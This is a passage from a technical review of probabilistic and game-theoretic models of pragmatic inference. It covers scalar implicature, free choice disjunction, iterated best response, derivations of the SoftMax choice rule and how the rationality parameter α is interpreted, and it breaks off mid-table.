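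Literal meanings narrow the choice of equilibrium, but more than one remains. *Quantity implicatures, exhaustive interpretation, and rational conversation* (Franke 2011) gives an example in which the speaker says "all" when some but not all things have a property and "some" when all of them do, and the listener decodes both messages correctly. This is an equilibrium with the highest possible payoff, though requiring speakers to be truthful would exclude it.

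The second example survives that requirement. It concerns the sentence "You may take an apple or a pear". In the standard logic of permission, the sentence is true if the hearer may take at least one of the two fruits. People nevertheless conclude that they may choose between them, which linguists call the free choice inference. Franke's game has three states and three messages:

| Message | Apple only | Pear only | Free choice |
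|---|---|---|---|
| "You may take an apple" | true | false | true |
| "You may take a pear" | false | true | true |
| "You may take an apple or a pear" | true | true | true |

A speaker could use the "or" sentence when only the apple is allowed, the pear sentence when only the pear is allowed, and the apple sentence when the hearer may choose. Every message is true, and a listener who knows the strategy always identifies the state. Nobody speaks English this way, but the speaker's and listener's strategies form an equilibrium, and no other pair of strategies gives either player more. Some refinements of Nash equilibrium exclude unwanted equilibria based on how a listener would react to an unused message. They don't exclude this one because the speaker uses all three messages.

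Equilibrium accounts can do better in restricted settings. *Explaining quantity implicatures* shows that, under certain conditions, a formal version of Grice's Quantity reasoning occurs in the unique equilibrium play of a signalling game. Franke had objected that an earlier version of this approach relied on strong assumptions about the alternative messages, which some of Franke's central examples violate.

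### Optimal assertions

Another way to select an equilibrium is to let the speaker plan for a listener who takes messages literally. In the model of Benz and van Rooij (2007), in *Optimal Assertions, and what they Implicate*, the listener has a decision to make and the speaker knows what it is. The solution works backwards from the decision. After message *m*, the listener updates on its literal meaning and takes the action *a*(*m*) with the highest expected payoff. The speaker foresees this. Among the messages that the speaker is certain are true, the speaker chooses one that maximises

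$$EU(m, o) = \sum_w P_o(w)\, U\big(a(m), w\big) - C(m)$$

where *U* is the payoff the two players share and any costs are very small. The restriction to true messages rules out the useful exaggerations that Sumers and colleagues found in their payoff speaker.

A listener who knows that the message was optimal can infer more than its literal meaning. In one of Grice's examples, A has run out of petrol and B says, "There is a garage round the corner." Benz and van Rooij give the walk to the garage a payoff of 10 if it has petrol and −1 if it does not, and doing nothing a payoff of 0, so A will go if the chance of petrol is better than 1 in 11. If B knows whether the garage has petrol, B would send A there only if the walk was worth making, so A can infer that the garage has petrol.

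The same reasoning explains why some implicatures fail to arise. A tourist in Amsterdam asks where to buy Italian wine and is told "At the central station." A department store may sell it too, but mentioning both places would not improve the tourist's chance of getting a bottle. The short answer was already optimal, so the tourist cannot infer that the station is the only place that sells it.

Benz and van Rooij derive scalar implicatures by giving the listener the task of identifying the state. Suppose that between one and four children came to a party, that the four numbers are equally likely, and that each numeral literally means "at least" that many. If three came, a literal listener would pick the right number with probability 1/2 after "three", 1/3 after "two" and 1/4 after "one". The speaker therefore says "three", and the listener infers that exactly three came. KL utility leads to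 the same choice, because taking logarithms preserves the order of these probabilities and an exact maximiser's choice depends only on that order.

Benz and van Rooij prove that their solution is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium gives either player more. The proof assumes that, whatever the speaker believes, some message leads the literal listener to the action the speaker thinks best. The free choice game violates this assumption. If the listener guesses one state after each message and breaks ties by a fixed rule, the three messages can lead to at most two of the three states. If the listener breaks ties at random instead, the speaker has no reason to use the "or" sentence, because in every state a shorter sentence is true and leaves fewer states open. One round of planning therefore cannot explain why anyone says "You may take an apple or a pear".

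### Iterated best response

Franke (2009), in *Signal to Act*, a doctoral dissertation that acknowledges Benz's theory of optimal assertions as a central influence, carries the reasoning further. In the iterated best response (IBR) model, each player makes the best reply to a less sophisticated partner. Franke gave a simplified algorithm in 2011 for games in which the states are equally likely and both players earn 1 if the listener names the right state and 0 otherwise:

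1. L0 hears a message and names any state in which it is true.
2. S1, in a given state, considers the messages after which L0 might name that state, and sends the one after which L0 has the fewest states to choose from.
3. L1, hearing a message, considers the states in which S1 might send it, and names the one in which S1 has the fewest messages to choose from.
4. S2 replies to L1 as S1 did to L0, L2 replies to S2, and so on until nothing changes.

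The counting works because a player with several best options may use any of them, and the partner considers each equally likely. A listener who might name any of three states after a message therefore names the right one with probability 1/3.

L1 cannot use Bayes' rule to interpret a message that S1 would not send in any state, because the calculation would divide zero by zero. Franke calls this a surprise message and stipulates that L1 interprets it literally. Similarly, if no message would get the listener to name the true state, the speaker sends any true message.

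The algorithm converges after one round for "some" and "all". L0 may choose either state after hearing "some", but only the all-state after hearing "all". In the all-state, S1 says "all" because L0 is certain to interpret it correctly. In the other state, S1 says "some", the only true message. L1 therefore interprets "some" as "some but not all" with certainty. The SoftMax model with α = 1 gave this interpretation a probability of only 3/4.

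When S1 always chooses a best message, even a strong prior cannot weaken the inference. If L1 began 90% sure that Alex would eat every cookie, L1 would still conclude from "some" that cookies were left, because S1 never says "some" when the plate is empty.

Franke also considers a sequence that starts with a naive speaker, who chooses at random among true messages. With equal priors, the first listener to reason about this speaker reaches the same conclusion, because the speaker would say "some" every time if cookies were left but only half the time if none were. Franke infers that simple scalar implicatures require only a truthful speaker, not an informative one. But if the all-state has a prior of 90%, the listener compares 0.9 × 1/2 with 0.1 × 1 and chooses the all-state. In Franke's full model, which allows unequal priors, later steps don't change this choice, so the implicature never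 appears.

For finite games with shared payoffs, Franke proves that the sequence always reaches a fixed point. In games where the task is to name the state, the fixed point is also an equilibrium. Many other equilibria exist, and literal meaning helps select this one by providing the starting point.

Égré and Spector express the same idea with KL utility and a speaker who may be unsure of the state. They call a speaker S and listener L an optimal pair if two conditions hold:

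$$S(m \mid o) \propto \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } m \text{ minimises } D_{KL}(P_o \,\|\, L_m) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$$L(w \mid m) \propto \sum_o P(w, o)\, S(m \mid o)$$

The first condition requires the speaker to send only messages that bring the listener's beliefs as close as possible to the speaker's own, choosing between tied messages with equal probability. The second requires the listener to interpret messages by applying Bayes' rule to this speaker's choices. Égré and Spector observe that infinitely many speaker-listener pairs satisfy both conditions. Neither condition mentions literal meaning, so even the pair that swaps the meanings of "some" and "all" qualifies. To single out one pair, they follow Franke and take the limit of a sequence that begins with L0. The second condition does not define how the listener interprets a message the speaker never sends, so Franke's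 model needs its extra rule.

### How the algorithm derives free choice

In the free choice game, the apple sentence leaves L0 with two possible states, the pear sentence with two, and the "or" sentence with three. If only the apple is allowed, S1 uses the apple sentence, because it gives L0 a 1/2 chance of being right, compared with 1/3 for the "or" sentence. S1 likewise uses the pear sentence if only the pear is allowed. If the hearer may choose, the apple and pear sentences tie at 1/2, so S1 may use either, and there is no state in which S1 uses the "or" sentence.

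When L1 hears the apple sentence, it concludes that only the apple is allowed, because S1 would always send that sentence if only the apple were allowed, but just half the time if the hearer could choose. S1 never sends the "or" sentence, so L1 interprets it literally.

This gives S2 a reason to say "or". When the hearer may choose, the apple and pear sentences would both mislead L1, while the "or" sentence gives L1 a 1/3 chance of getting the right answer. In the other two states, S2 has a message that L1 is certain to understand. L2 can therefore conclude from "or" that the hearer may choose.

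| Message | States L0 may name | States L1 may name | States L2 may name |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You may take an apple" | apple only, free choice | apple only | apple only |
| "You may take a pear" | pear only, free choice | pear only | pear only |
| "You may take an apple or a pear" | all three | all three | free choice |

The sequence that starts with a naive speaker ends with the same result. If the modeller adds the message "You may take an apple and a pear" and distinguishes permission to take both from permission to take just one, L2 also infers from "or" that the hearer may not take both.

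The same table of truth values fits "If you eat an apple or a pear, you will feel better", so Franke can also explain why people take it to mean that either fruit would help. But the table also fits "Martha is in love with Alf or Bert", and the algorithm wrongly predicts that listeners will take this to mean she is in love with both. Franke answers that a speaker who uses a plain "or" usually does not know which alternative is true, whereas the speaker in this game knows everything relevant. If the modeller adds states in which the speaker is uncertain, the listener correctly infers that the speaker does not know whether it is Alf or Bert.

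The derivation also has a problem when there are three fruits. Depending on where the sequence starts, the longer "or" sentence is either a surprise message or means that exactly two of the three fruits are allowed. Franke can get the right result by assuming that each extra alternative makes a sentence more costly and that states with fewer permissions are more likely. Franke also suggests that people may work out the simple case and extend the pattern to longer lists.

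### Free choice with SoftMax speakers

Champollion, Alsop and Grosu (2019), in *Free choice disjunction as a rational speech act*, object to the step that depends on surprise because they find its two assumptions implausible. The first is that S2 believes L1 would never expect the "or" sentence and would interpret it literally on hearing it. The second is that L2 believes S2 reasons this way.

A SoftMax speaker sends every true message with some probability, so no true message is a complete surprise. But changing only the choice rule makes the free choice inference disappear. In the three-state game at α = 1, S1 says "or" 40% of the time when only the apple is allowed and 25% of the time when the hearer may choose, because S1 then has two better messages. L1 therefore treats "or" as evidence against free choice and lowers its probability from 1/3 to 0.24. Franke's rule for surprise messages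 would have left it at 1/3. As α rises, the probability falls further, towards 0.20. Champollion and colleagues report that no value of α restores the inference and that further rounds of reasoning do not help.

Champollion and colleagues solve this by making the messages ambiguous, as in the lexical-uncertainty models of Bergen and colleagues. L1 considers two interpretations. On the first, the sentences have their standard logical meanings. On the second, "You may take an apple" means that only the apple is allowed. Champollion and colleagues stipulate these stronger meanings, but note that a silent operator proposed by the linguist Danny Fox would produce them. They also include the "and" sentence and use five states: apple only, pear only, either but not both, any number, and both but only together.

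On the second interpretation, the apple sentence would forbid the pear, so a speaker who wants to offer a choice can truthfully use only the "or" sentence. At α = 100, L1 assigns probability 1/2 to "either but not both" after "or", 1/2 to "any number" and almost nothing to the rest. Free choice therefore appears at L1, one round earlier than in Franke's derivation. At α = 2, the two free choice states together receive 70%, up from a prior of 40%.

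The model also distinguishes free choice from the inference that the hearer may not take both fruits. A speaker can cancel the latter by adding "In fact, you may take both", but cannot easily cancel free choice. Champollion and colleagues attribute this difference to the prior. If "any number" starts at 75% and the other states share the rest equally, it rises to 92% after "or", and the "not both" inference vanishes. If "apple only" starts at 75% instead, free choice remains almost certain. But this second result depends on the near-exact speaker. With the same prior at α = 2, their equations give the two free choice states a combined probability of only 17%.

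The ambiguity explains more of this result than the SoftMax rule does. An exact maximiser with the same two interpretations would also use the "or" sentence in both free choice states, on the second interpretation, so L1 would reach the same conclusion without encountering an unexpected message. Champollion and colleagues replace Franke's assumption about unexpected messages with an assumption about what the shorter sentences can mean.

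### Categorical predictions and variable speakers

Models with exact optimality suit inferences that people treat as certain. Someone told "You may take an apple or a pear" normally concludes that they may choose either, not just that this is somewhat more likely. These models also have few free parameters. IBR has no rationality parameter, and when priors are equal and messages have no costs, its predictions can be worked out by counting.

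The modeller still has to decide which messages the speaker could have used. If "some but not all" is available at no extra cost, S1 has a fully informative message for each state, so it never says "some". L1 then interprets "some" literally, so the implicature disappears. Franke accepts this dependence and offers the model as a theory of how people reason about alternatives, not of which alternatives they consider.

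The main objection is that people's choices vary. If one person describes an empty plate with "some", the model fails as a description of behaviour. The model may also require more steps of reasoning than people usually take. Franke cites experiments with economic games in which most people take one or two steps of best-reply reasoning the first time they play, but the listener who infers free choice is four replies away from L0.

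Franke replies that the model describes a "generalized and idealized pragmatic competence", and says it would be "ludicrous" to suppose that people calculate every implicature through such a sequence. This is a reasonable defence of a theory about what sentences convey, but a model of how often people use each message also needs some account of departures from the best choice. The simplest would be a fixed rate of error, divided equally among the other true messages. But if four children came to the party, a speaker who erred this way would say "one" as often as "three", although a literal listener is twice as likely to guess the right number after hearing "three".

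## The SoftMax rule and what approximate rationality means

If four children came to the party, a SoftMax speaker with α = 1 says "four" 48% of the time, "three" 24%, "two" 16% and "one" 12%. This speaker makes worse mistakes less often, unlike a speaker with a fixed rate of error.

### The odds between two messages

The SoftMax rule gives each message a probability proportional to exp(α*U*). Dividing the probability of one message by that of another cancels the denominator they share. For a speaker who knows the state, this leaves

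$$\frac{S(m \mid w)}{S(m' \mid w)} = e^{\alpha\,[U(m,w) - U(m',w)]} = \left(\frac{L(w \mid m)}{L(w \mid m')}\right)^{\alpha} e^{-\alpha\,[C(m) - C(m')]}$$

If the two messages have the same cost, the speaker's odds of choosing one over the other are the ratio of the probabilities the listener would give the true state after hearing each, raised to the power α. In the all-state of the cookie example that ratio is 2, so the odds in favour of "all" are 2 to the power α, or 2 to 1 at α = 1 and 16 to 1 at α = 4.

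| α | S1 says "all" in the all-state | L1's belief in "some but not all" after "some" |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| 2 | 4/5 | 5/6 |
| 4 | 16/17 | 17/18 |
| infinity | 1 | 1 |

As α falls towards 0, S1 approaches Franke's naive speaker, who chooses at random among the true messages, and L1 still moves from 1/2 to 2/3. Any rise above 2/3 comes from S1's preference for the more informative word. As α grows without limit, S1 approaches an exact maximiser, which Grusdt and colleagues call "hyperrational", and divides its choices equally among any messages that tie for best. A negative α would make S1 favour the worst messages, especially false ones, and Scontras and colleagues treat a model that requires a negative α as misspecified.

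In this formula α multiplies the cost as well, so a higher α makes the speaker both more informative and more averse to cost. *When redundancy is useful* (2019), which studies descriptions with more adjectives than they need, gives informativeness and cost separate weights. A speaker can then care a great deal about being understood and very little about brevity. With a weight of 1 on informativeness and 0 on cost, the speaker chooses proportionally, as the simplest S1 does. Psychologists call this probability matching.

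### Why α has no meaning apart from the scale of utility

If one message is better than another by exactly one unit of utility, α is the logarithm of the odds of choosing the better one over the other. Franke and Degen's *The softmax function* gives the example of α = 5, which makes the better option about 150 times as likely as the other. Whether that is a high degree of rationality depends on how large a difference one unit is.

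The unit of utility is partly a matter of convention. In the all-state, the utility of "all" exceeds that of "some" by 0.69 with natural logarithms and by exactly 1 with logarithms to base 2. The odds are 2 to 1 in favour of "all" if α is 1 in the first case and 0.69 in the second. In general, multiplying every utility by a constant and dividing α by the same constant leaves the speaker's choice probabilities unchanged. Two papers that report different values of α may therefore describe the same behaviour.

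Stakes create the same ambiguity. Schwarz points out that the SoftMax model already allows for them, since a speaker for whom information is worth ten times as much has utilities ten times as large. From choices in a single situation, nobody could distinguish this speaker from one with ordinary stakes and ten times the α. (In many statistical models the scores are free to take any value, so analysts fix α at 1 and lose nothing. An RSA model derives its scores from literal meanings, which is why α can be estimated at all.)

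Some authors write the rule with a temperature, equal to 1/α. The name comes from statistical physics, where the same formula describes how a system spreads over states of different energy when hot and settles into the lowest when cold. A speaker at low temperature comes close to maximising utility exactly.

To compare speakers across situations, Franke and Degen suggest placing a speaker's average utility on a scale from 0 (random choice) to 1 (exact maximisation). In the all-state, S1 scores 1/3 on this scale at α = 1 and 15/17 at α = 4. The same α would give different scores if the utilities were different. Scontras and colleagues conclude that the value of α generally has no direct theoretical interpretation.

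Many other functions would also give better messages higher probabilities, so the form of the SoftMax rule still needs explaining. The rule has three well-known derivations, which start from quite different assumptions about the person choosing.

### Luce's choice axiom

The psychologist Duncan Luce began with a condition on choice probabilities, in a book of 1959. Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2021), in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, state it as follows. Let *p*(*a*, *A*) be the probability of choosing *a* from the set *A*, and let *B* be a smaller set that lies within *A* and contains *a*. Then

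$$p(a, A) = p(a, B)\; p(B, A)$$

Choosing *a* directly is as likely as first choosing the group *B* and then picking *a* from it. Equivalently, the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are available.

If every option also has a positive probability, the exponential form follows. Let *r* be any option, and let *v*(*a*) be the logarithm of the odds of *a* against *r* when only those two are available. In any larger set that contains both, the odds of *a* against *r* are still exp(*v*(*a*)), so the odds of *a* against any other option *b* in the set are exp(*v*(*a*) − *v*(*b*)). Removing *r* does not change these odds, so the probabilities in any set are proportional to exp(*v*).

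The theorem shows that some scale *v* exists but does not connect it with anything the chooser wants, so a modeller who sets *v* equal to α times the KL utility adds a hypothesis about speakers.

RSA speakers also break the requirement of positive probability, because they never send false messages. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that, without this requirement, a chooser who satisfies the axiom behaves as if in two stages, first keeping only the best options under some fixed ranking and then choosing among them by Luce's formula. For S1, the ranking places all true messages equally high and above all false ones. An exact maximiser who breaks ties at random also satisfies the axiom, with a ranking by utility. The axiom therefore does not distinguish a SoftMax speaker, who keeps every true message in the first stage, from an exact one, who keeps only the messages with the highest utility.

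Luce offered the axiom as a deliberately simple theory with testable consequences, not as the correct theory of choice, according to an account of his work in Decision Science News. It left out similarity between options, context effects and response times. Rodríguez, in notes on statistical models, says that whether other alternatives are irrelevant depends very much on the nature of the choices. In RSA models the condition is most plausible for S1, since L0 interprets each message without regard to the others. At the next level, adding a message can change how L1 interprets the existing ones, and therefore the utilities S2 compares.

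### Exact maximisation with noisy utilities

In the second derivation, the speaker always picks the message with the highest apparent utility, *U*(*m*) + ε, where ε is a random error drawn afresh for every message on every occasion. The economist Daniel McFadden built a theory of discrete choice on this idea in the 1970s. The derivation requires the errors to be independent and to follow a Gumbel distribution, in which the probability of an error below *x* is exp(−exp(−α*x*)). Under this distribution, large overestimates are more common than equally large underestimates.

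To prove that SoftMax results, write *a*ₘ for exp(α*U*(*m*)). The apparent utility of *m* is below *x* with probability exp(−*a*ₘ*t*), where *t* stands for exp(−α*x*). Message *m* wins if the apparent utilities of all the others are below its own. Adding up over every value that its own could take gives

$$P(m \text{ wins}) = \int_0^\infty a_m e^{-a_m t} \prod_{m' \neq m} e^{-a_{m'} t}\, dt = \frac{a_m}{\sum_{m'} a_{m'}}$$

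which is the SoftMax rule.

The errors have a standard deviation of about 1.28/α. At α = 1 that is nearly twice the real difference of 0.69 between "all" and "some", and S1 gets their order wrong a third of the time. At α = 4 the standard deviation is 0.32. Franke and Degen note that normally distributed errors produce a different formula, so anyone who takes this derivation as a description of a mental process must assume a rather specific kind of error. They advise modellers who know something about the real source of noise to model it directly.

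As a theory of mistakes, the SoftMax rule also allows only errors about how informative a true message is. The speaker never misjudges whether a message is true, because no finite error can offset the infinite penalty on a false one.

McFadden's own interpretation did not require people to make mistakes. In Access Magazine, he described starting from a population with a distribution of tastes, in which the attributes of the options determine where people switch from one to another. Each person's choices may be completely consistent, and the probabilities describe the share of people who prefer each option.

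### Expected utility plus entropy

The third derivation has no errors in it. Suppose the speaker chooses not a message but a whole set of probabilities S, so as to maximise

$$\sum_m S(m)\,U(m) + \frac{1}{\alpha} H(S), \qquad H(S) = -\sum_m S(m) \ln S(m)$$

The entropy *H* is 0 if the speaker always uses the same message, and greatest if the speaker uses all of them equally often. Let S* be the SoftMax probabilities and *Z* the sum of exp(α*U*) over all messages. Since ln S*(*m*) = α*U*(*m*) − ln *Z*, the quantity to be maximised can be rewritten as

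$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\Big[\ln Z - D_{KL}(S \,\|\, S^*)\Big]$$

The first term does not depend on S, and the divergence is 0 only when S = S*. SoftMax is therefore the unique best policy. (The divergence here compares two ways of choosing messages, not two people's beliefs.)

Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy (2020), in *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning*, explain the value of entropy as saved effort, since selecting words precisely takes work that choosing at random does not. They also show that the speaker and the listener improve a joint objective that includes entropy. Steverson, Brandenburger and Glimcher (2017) give a similar account of choice in general. Their "rationally imprecise" decision maker balances the value of the outcomes against a penalty for reducing randomness. They connect this behaviour with normalisation, a computation the brain uses to represent the values of options.

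Franke and Degen offer two other readings of the SoftMax rule. On one, the entropy reflects what the analyst doesn't know. Suppose someone chooses among three options worth 0, 1 and 1 and earns 0.75 on average. Choosing them with probabilities of 0.25, 0.75 and 0 would produce this average, but so would 0.25, 0.375 and 0.375. An analyst who knows only the values and the average has no reason to think the person favours one of the two equal options. SoftMax gives the second set of probabilities, which has the highest entropy of all those with that average. On the other reading, the world changes, and the chooser varies the choice to notice when an option has improved. Franke and Degen call this rationale informal.

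The derivation also limits how much a SoftMax speaker can lose. Let *U*\* be the utility of the best message, and *n* the number of messages. Always using the best message has an entropy of 0 and so scores exactly *U*\* on the combined measure. The SoftMax policy scores at least as much, because nothing scores more. Therefore

$$U^* - \sum_m S^*(m)\,U(m) \;\le\; \frac{H(S^*)}{\alpha} \;\le\; \frac{\ln n}{\alpha}$$

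The last step holds because the entropy of a probability distribution over *n* messages is at most ln *n*. With six messages and α = 10, the expected loss is at most 0.18. A speaker would lose 0.18 by always using a message that led the listener to give the truth a probability of 0.84 instead of 1. The largest expected loss that can actually occur is 0.08, when the other five messages all have a utility about 0.18 below that of the best one.

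In that worst case the speaker uses the best message only 55% of the time. "Approximately rational" is a claim about how much utility the speaker gives up, and a speaker can be very close to optimal by that measure while often saying something other than the best thing. The limit also grows with the number of true messages, though slowly: with a million of them it is 1.38 at α = 10. (False messages don't count towards *n*.)

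### The problem of synonyms

A speaker who values entropy benefits from having more messages, even if they don't let anyone express anything new. Suppose the cookie speaker has a third message, "every one", with the same meaning and cost as "all". At α = 1, the weights in the all-state are then 1 for "all", 1 for "every one" and 1/2 for "some", so the probability of "some" falls from 1/3 to 1/5. L1 therefore draws a stronger conclusion from "some", and raises the probability of "some but not all" from 3/4 to 5/6.

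Adding a synonym for "some" has the opposite effect. In the state where cookies are left, the speaker uses each of the two weaker words with probability 1/2. In the all-state, the speaker uses each with probability 1/4. When the listener hears either word, the probability they assign to "some but not all" is now 2/3 instead of 3/4.

These additions do not affect an exact maximiser. In the all-state, this speaker alternates between "all" and "every one" but still never says "some", so the listener is as certain as before.

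Transport economists illustrate the problem with a commuter who is equally likely to take a car or a red bus. If the city adds blue buses that are otherwise identical, Luce's axiom keeps the odds between the car and the red bus at 1 to 1, so all three options get a probability of 1/3. Under the axiom, painting half the buses blue would thus lower the probability of driving from 1/2 to 1/3. In the cookie example, the odds between "all" and "some" also stay at 2 to 1 when "every one" is added, and both become less likely.

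A speaker with two equally good words can alternate between them without losing utility, and the added entropy raises the value of the pair by (ln 2)/α. A higher α shrinks this bonus but not its effect on the odds, because the rule multiplies utilities by α. With *k* words for "all", the odds against "some" in the all-state are *k* × 2^α to 1.

This makes α harder to estimate. Speakers with two words for "all" and α = 1 use "some" exactly as rarely as speakers with one word and α = 2. A researcher who counted the two words as one would conclude that speakers were twice as rational as they are.

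The number of messages matters even when none are synonyms. In the free choice game, "or" became evidence against free choice partly because of the number of better messages competing with it.

One reply is to give each message a prior weight P(*m*), for how readily it comes to mind:

$$S(m \mid w) \propto P(m)\, L(w \mid m)^{\alpha}$$

Spinoso-Di Piano, Austin and colleagues (2025) include a prior over utterances in the speaker's rule in *(RSA)²*, a model of irony and hyperbole. If "some" has a prior of 1/2, and "all" and "every one" have 1/4 each, the probability of "some" in the all-state returns to 1/3, and L1's belief that "some" means "some but not all" returns to 3/4.

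The parameter α scales a message's cost but not its prior. Scontras and colleagues defend this difference on the grounds that a more rational speaker should economise more strictly on effort, but has no reason to stick more strictly to the words that come to mind first. As α grows, the prior's influence fades until it only breaks ties. In the entropy derivation, adding the prior replaces *H*(S) with −D_KL(S ‖ P), so the speaker is penalised for departing from the prior instead of from a uniform distribution over messages. The loss is then at most ln(1/P(*m*\*))/α, where *m*\* is the best message, so a speaker can lose more when the best message has a low prior probability.

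But this repair works only if the two synonyms share the weight that "all" had alone. If every word had the same prior, the problem would return. Taking the priors from word frequencies would avoid this, but it might count informativeness twice, since a word may be frequent because it is often the best thing to say.

Zaslavsky and colleagues calculate the word frequencies within the model. They noticed a related bias in a game where speakers describe faces by features such as glasses and a hat, when they added the word "friend", which fits every face. At α = 0.5, their standard RSA speaker uses all the words almost equally often and conveys little. In their revised model, the speaker weights each message by how often speakers use it across all states, and says only "friend". The revised model penalises a speaker for varying word choice with the state, rather than for every departure from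 random use. Splitting one word into two that speakers use in the same proportions in every state does not increase that variation, so adding a synonym gives the speaker no advantage.

Another reply is to group the alternatives, so that the speaker first chooses between conveying "all" and conveying "some", and then picks a word. This restores the original predictions for perfect synonyms, but many words overlap in meaning without being identical. McFadden's theory allows for degrees of similarity by letting the errors of similar options be correlated. If a speaker who overrates "all" also tends to overrate "every one", the second word adds little to the pair's combined weight. In the usual version for groups, a parameter λ runs from 0 for identical errors to 1 for independent ones, and two synonyms together weigh 2^λ times as much as one. At λ = 1/2, the probability of "some" is 0.26, between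 1/3 for identical errors and 1/5 for independent ones. Small (1984) extended the approach to ordered options, where neighbours are the most alike. Numerals would be an obvious application. Grouping adds at least one parameter and requires a decision about which words belong together.

In practice, modellers usually leave synonyms off the list of messages instead. They have to restrict the list anyway because, as Schwarz explains, treating "some but not all" as an alternative to "some" would create pressure towards the implicature "all". Exact maximisers are affected only by what the listed messages can convey, but a plain SoftMax speaker is also affected by how many of them convey the same thing.

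An experiment with a fixed list of possible answers could test whether people share this sensitivity. Adding "every one" to the list should make "some" noticeably rarer if the plain rule is right, and should make no difference if speakers group synonyms.

### Error, effort, taste or ignorance

Each derivation suggests a different interpretation of α. On the noise derivation, a low α means that speakers judge messages badly, or that they have preferences the model leaves out, such as a liking for short words. On the entropy derivation, it means that choosing precisely takes a lot of effort, or merely that the analyst knows little. All four interpretations lead to the same formula, so a single set of choice frequencies cannot distinguish them, though other observations might.

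The simplest test is to ask the same person repeatedly. If a third of the population always says "some" about an empty plate and the rest always say "all", the pooled data look exactly like data from a SoftMax speaker with α = 1. Only repeated answers from the same people would reveal their stable habits. The difference also matters to listeners. A listener who hears "some" from a stranger should be 3/4 sure that cookies are left. If the speaker is a friend who always says "all" when it is true, the listener should be certain. If the friend always says "some", the listener should stay at 1/2.

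Suppose the stakes rise, so that information becomes four times as valuable to both parties. If α reflects how much speakers dislike effort, and that dislike stays the same, the odds of "all" over "some" rise from 2 to 1 to 16 to 1. They rise by the same amount if α reflects a liking for certain words, so raising the stakes does not distinguish effort from taste. But if α reflects errors in judging how informative the messages are, those errors grow in proportion to the stakes, so the odds stay the same unless speakers also think harder. Time pressure and tiredness should lower α if it reflects error or effort, but have little effect if it reflects settled tastes. Schwarz expects α to depend on a speaker's cognitive abilities, alertness and intoxication, which fits the error and effort accounts.

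Woodford (2022), in *Noisy Cognition and Economic Decision Making*, distinguishes noise in comparing the values of options, as in Luce's model and SoftMax, from noise in how people represent the options. Noisy representations can shift the average judgement as well as make judgements more variable. Woodford cites an experiment by Polania and colleagues in which time pressure changed people's average ratings of foods. Noisy representations can also make a choice depend on what a person has seen in other trials. When Frydman and Jin asked people whether a number was above or below 65, people made more mistakes with numbers near 65 if the other trials covered a wider range. A SoftMax speaker with a fixed α would not be affected by the other trials in this way.

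One of Woodford's tests is weaker evidence against RSA models. Khaw and colleagues found that choices between a small gamble and a certain sum depend on the ratio of the amounts, whereas a SoftMax chooser who values money in proportion to its amount would respond to the difference. KL utility is logarithmic, so an RSA speaker responds to ratios of probabilities.

Scontras and colleagues describe a speaker whose noise lies in the representation. This speaker draws one state at random from their own beliefs and chooses a message as if it were the truth, rather than weighing all the states that might be true. Scontras and colleagues infer from the published plots that Goodman and Stuhlmüller used this simpler model in 2013. Under KL utility, the speaker who is 99% sure that Alex ate all the cookies never says "all". In the sampling model at α = 1, the same speaker says it about 66% of the time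 and is occasionally wrong. No value of α would make the KL speaker say it often, so how often people assert what they are almost sure of is evidence about where the noise enters.

If α reflects the analyst's ignorance, it should rise as the model improves. If adding word frequency or politeness to the utility lets a higher α fit the same choices, then part of the apparent randomness came from what the earlier model left out. McFadden (2000) describes a similar change in economics. Traditional consumer theory attributed deviations from its predictions to errors in the data rather than to unobserved factors within or across people, so it did not describe how those deviations were distributed.

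In an RSA model, SoftMax probabilities can reflect the listener's uncertainty as well as the analyst's. When L1 interprets a message, these probabilities describe what L1 expects of a speaker, and L1 may be unsure of a speaker's tastes even if the speaker never makes a mistake. An α estimated from listeners' interpretations therefore measures their expectations and may differ from the α that describes how speakers behave. Experimenters cannot easily change those expectations directly, because telling participants that a speaker is more or less rational may prompt further pragmatic inferences, as Scontras and colleagues warn.

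## Which messages each rule predicts

An exact maximiser and a SoftMax speaker can have the same KL utility. A prediction that holds under both choice rules comes from the utility, while one that holds under only one of them depends partly on the choice rule.

### "Around 4" at successive levels

Égré and colleagues ran a simulation to test whether repeated reasoning makes the speaker more likely to choose "around". The quantity runs from 0 to 8, and the speaker has six messages: "around 4", "exactly 4" and a "between" message for each of four ranges (3 to 5, 2 to 6, 1 to 7 and 0 to 8). No message has a cost, and α is 10. There are nine possible observations, and in one of them the speaker learns that the value is 4. Each of the others leaves the speaker with one of the four ranges and with beliefs that are either flat across the range or peaked at 4. Wider ranges have a higher prior probability,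 and flat beliefs are four times as likely as peaked beliefs over the same range.

| Speaker's beliefs | First speaker says "around 4" | Fifth speaker says "around 4" |
|---|---|---|
| Peaked, 2 to 6 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Peaked, 1 to 7 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| Peaked, 0 to 8 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Flat, 2 to 6 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Flat, 1 to 7 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Flat, 0 to 8 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

When the speaker's beliefs cover the range 2 to 6 and peak within it, the first speaker chooses "between 2 and 6" 68% of the time. This message gives the range exactly but does not convey the peak. The fifth speaker chooses it only 41% of the time and chooses "around 4" most often.

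Égré and colleagues argue in a footnote that an exact maximiser could not make this switch, because an exact first speaker with these beliefs would never say "around 4", so L1 and later listeners could not interpret it. But L1 can interpret the message if an exact S1 with some other beliefs would use it, and their tables show that S1 says "around 4" when its beliefs peak on 1 to 7 or on 0 to 8. The second observation is four times as probable as the first, so on hearing "around 4", L1 mixes the two sets of beliefs with weights of 0.2 and 0.8. L1 then gives probability 0.28 to 4, 0.22 to each of 3 and 5, and 0.11 to each of 2 and 6.

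After "between 2 and 6", L1 mixes the flat and the peaked beliefs on that range, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The corresponding probabilities are 0.235, 0.21 and 0.17. The second speaker, who gives 4 a probability of 0.375, 3 and 5 together 0.5, and 2 and 6 together 0.125, compares the surprisals to expect from L1:

$$\text{"around 4"}: \; 0.375(1.27) + 0.5(1.51) + 0.125(2.24) \approx 1.51$$

$$\text{"between 2 and 6"}: \; 0.375(1.45) + 0.5(1.56) + 0.125(1.76) \approx 1.54$$

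Lower is better, so the exact maximiser switches to "around 4" after all. It also switches sooner than the SoftMax speaker does:

| Listener | Surprisal after "around 4" | Surprisal after "between 2 and 6" |
|---|---|---|
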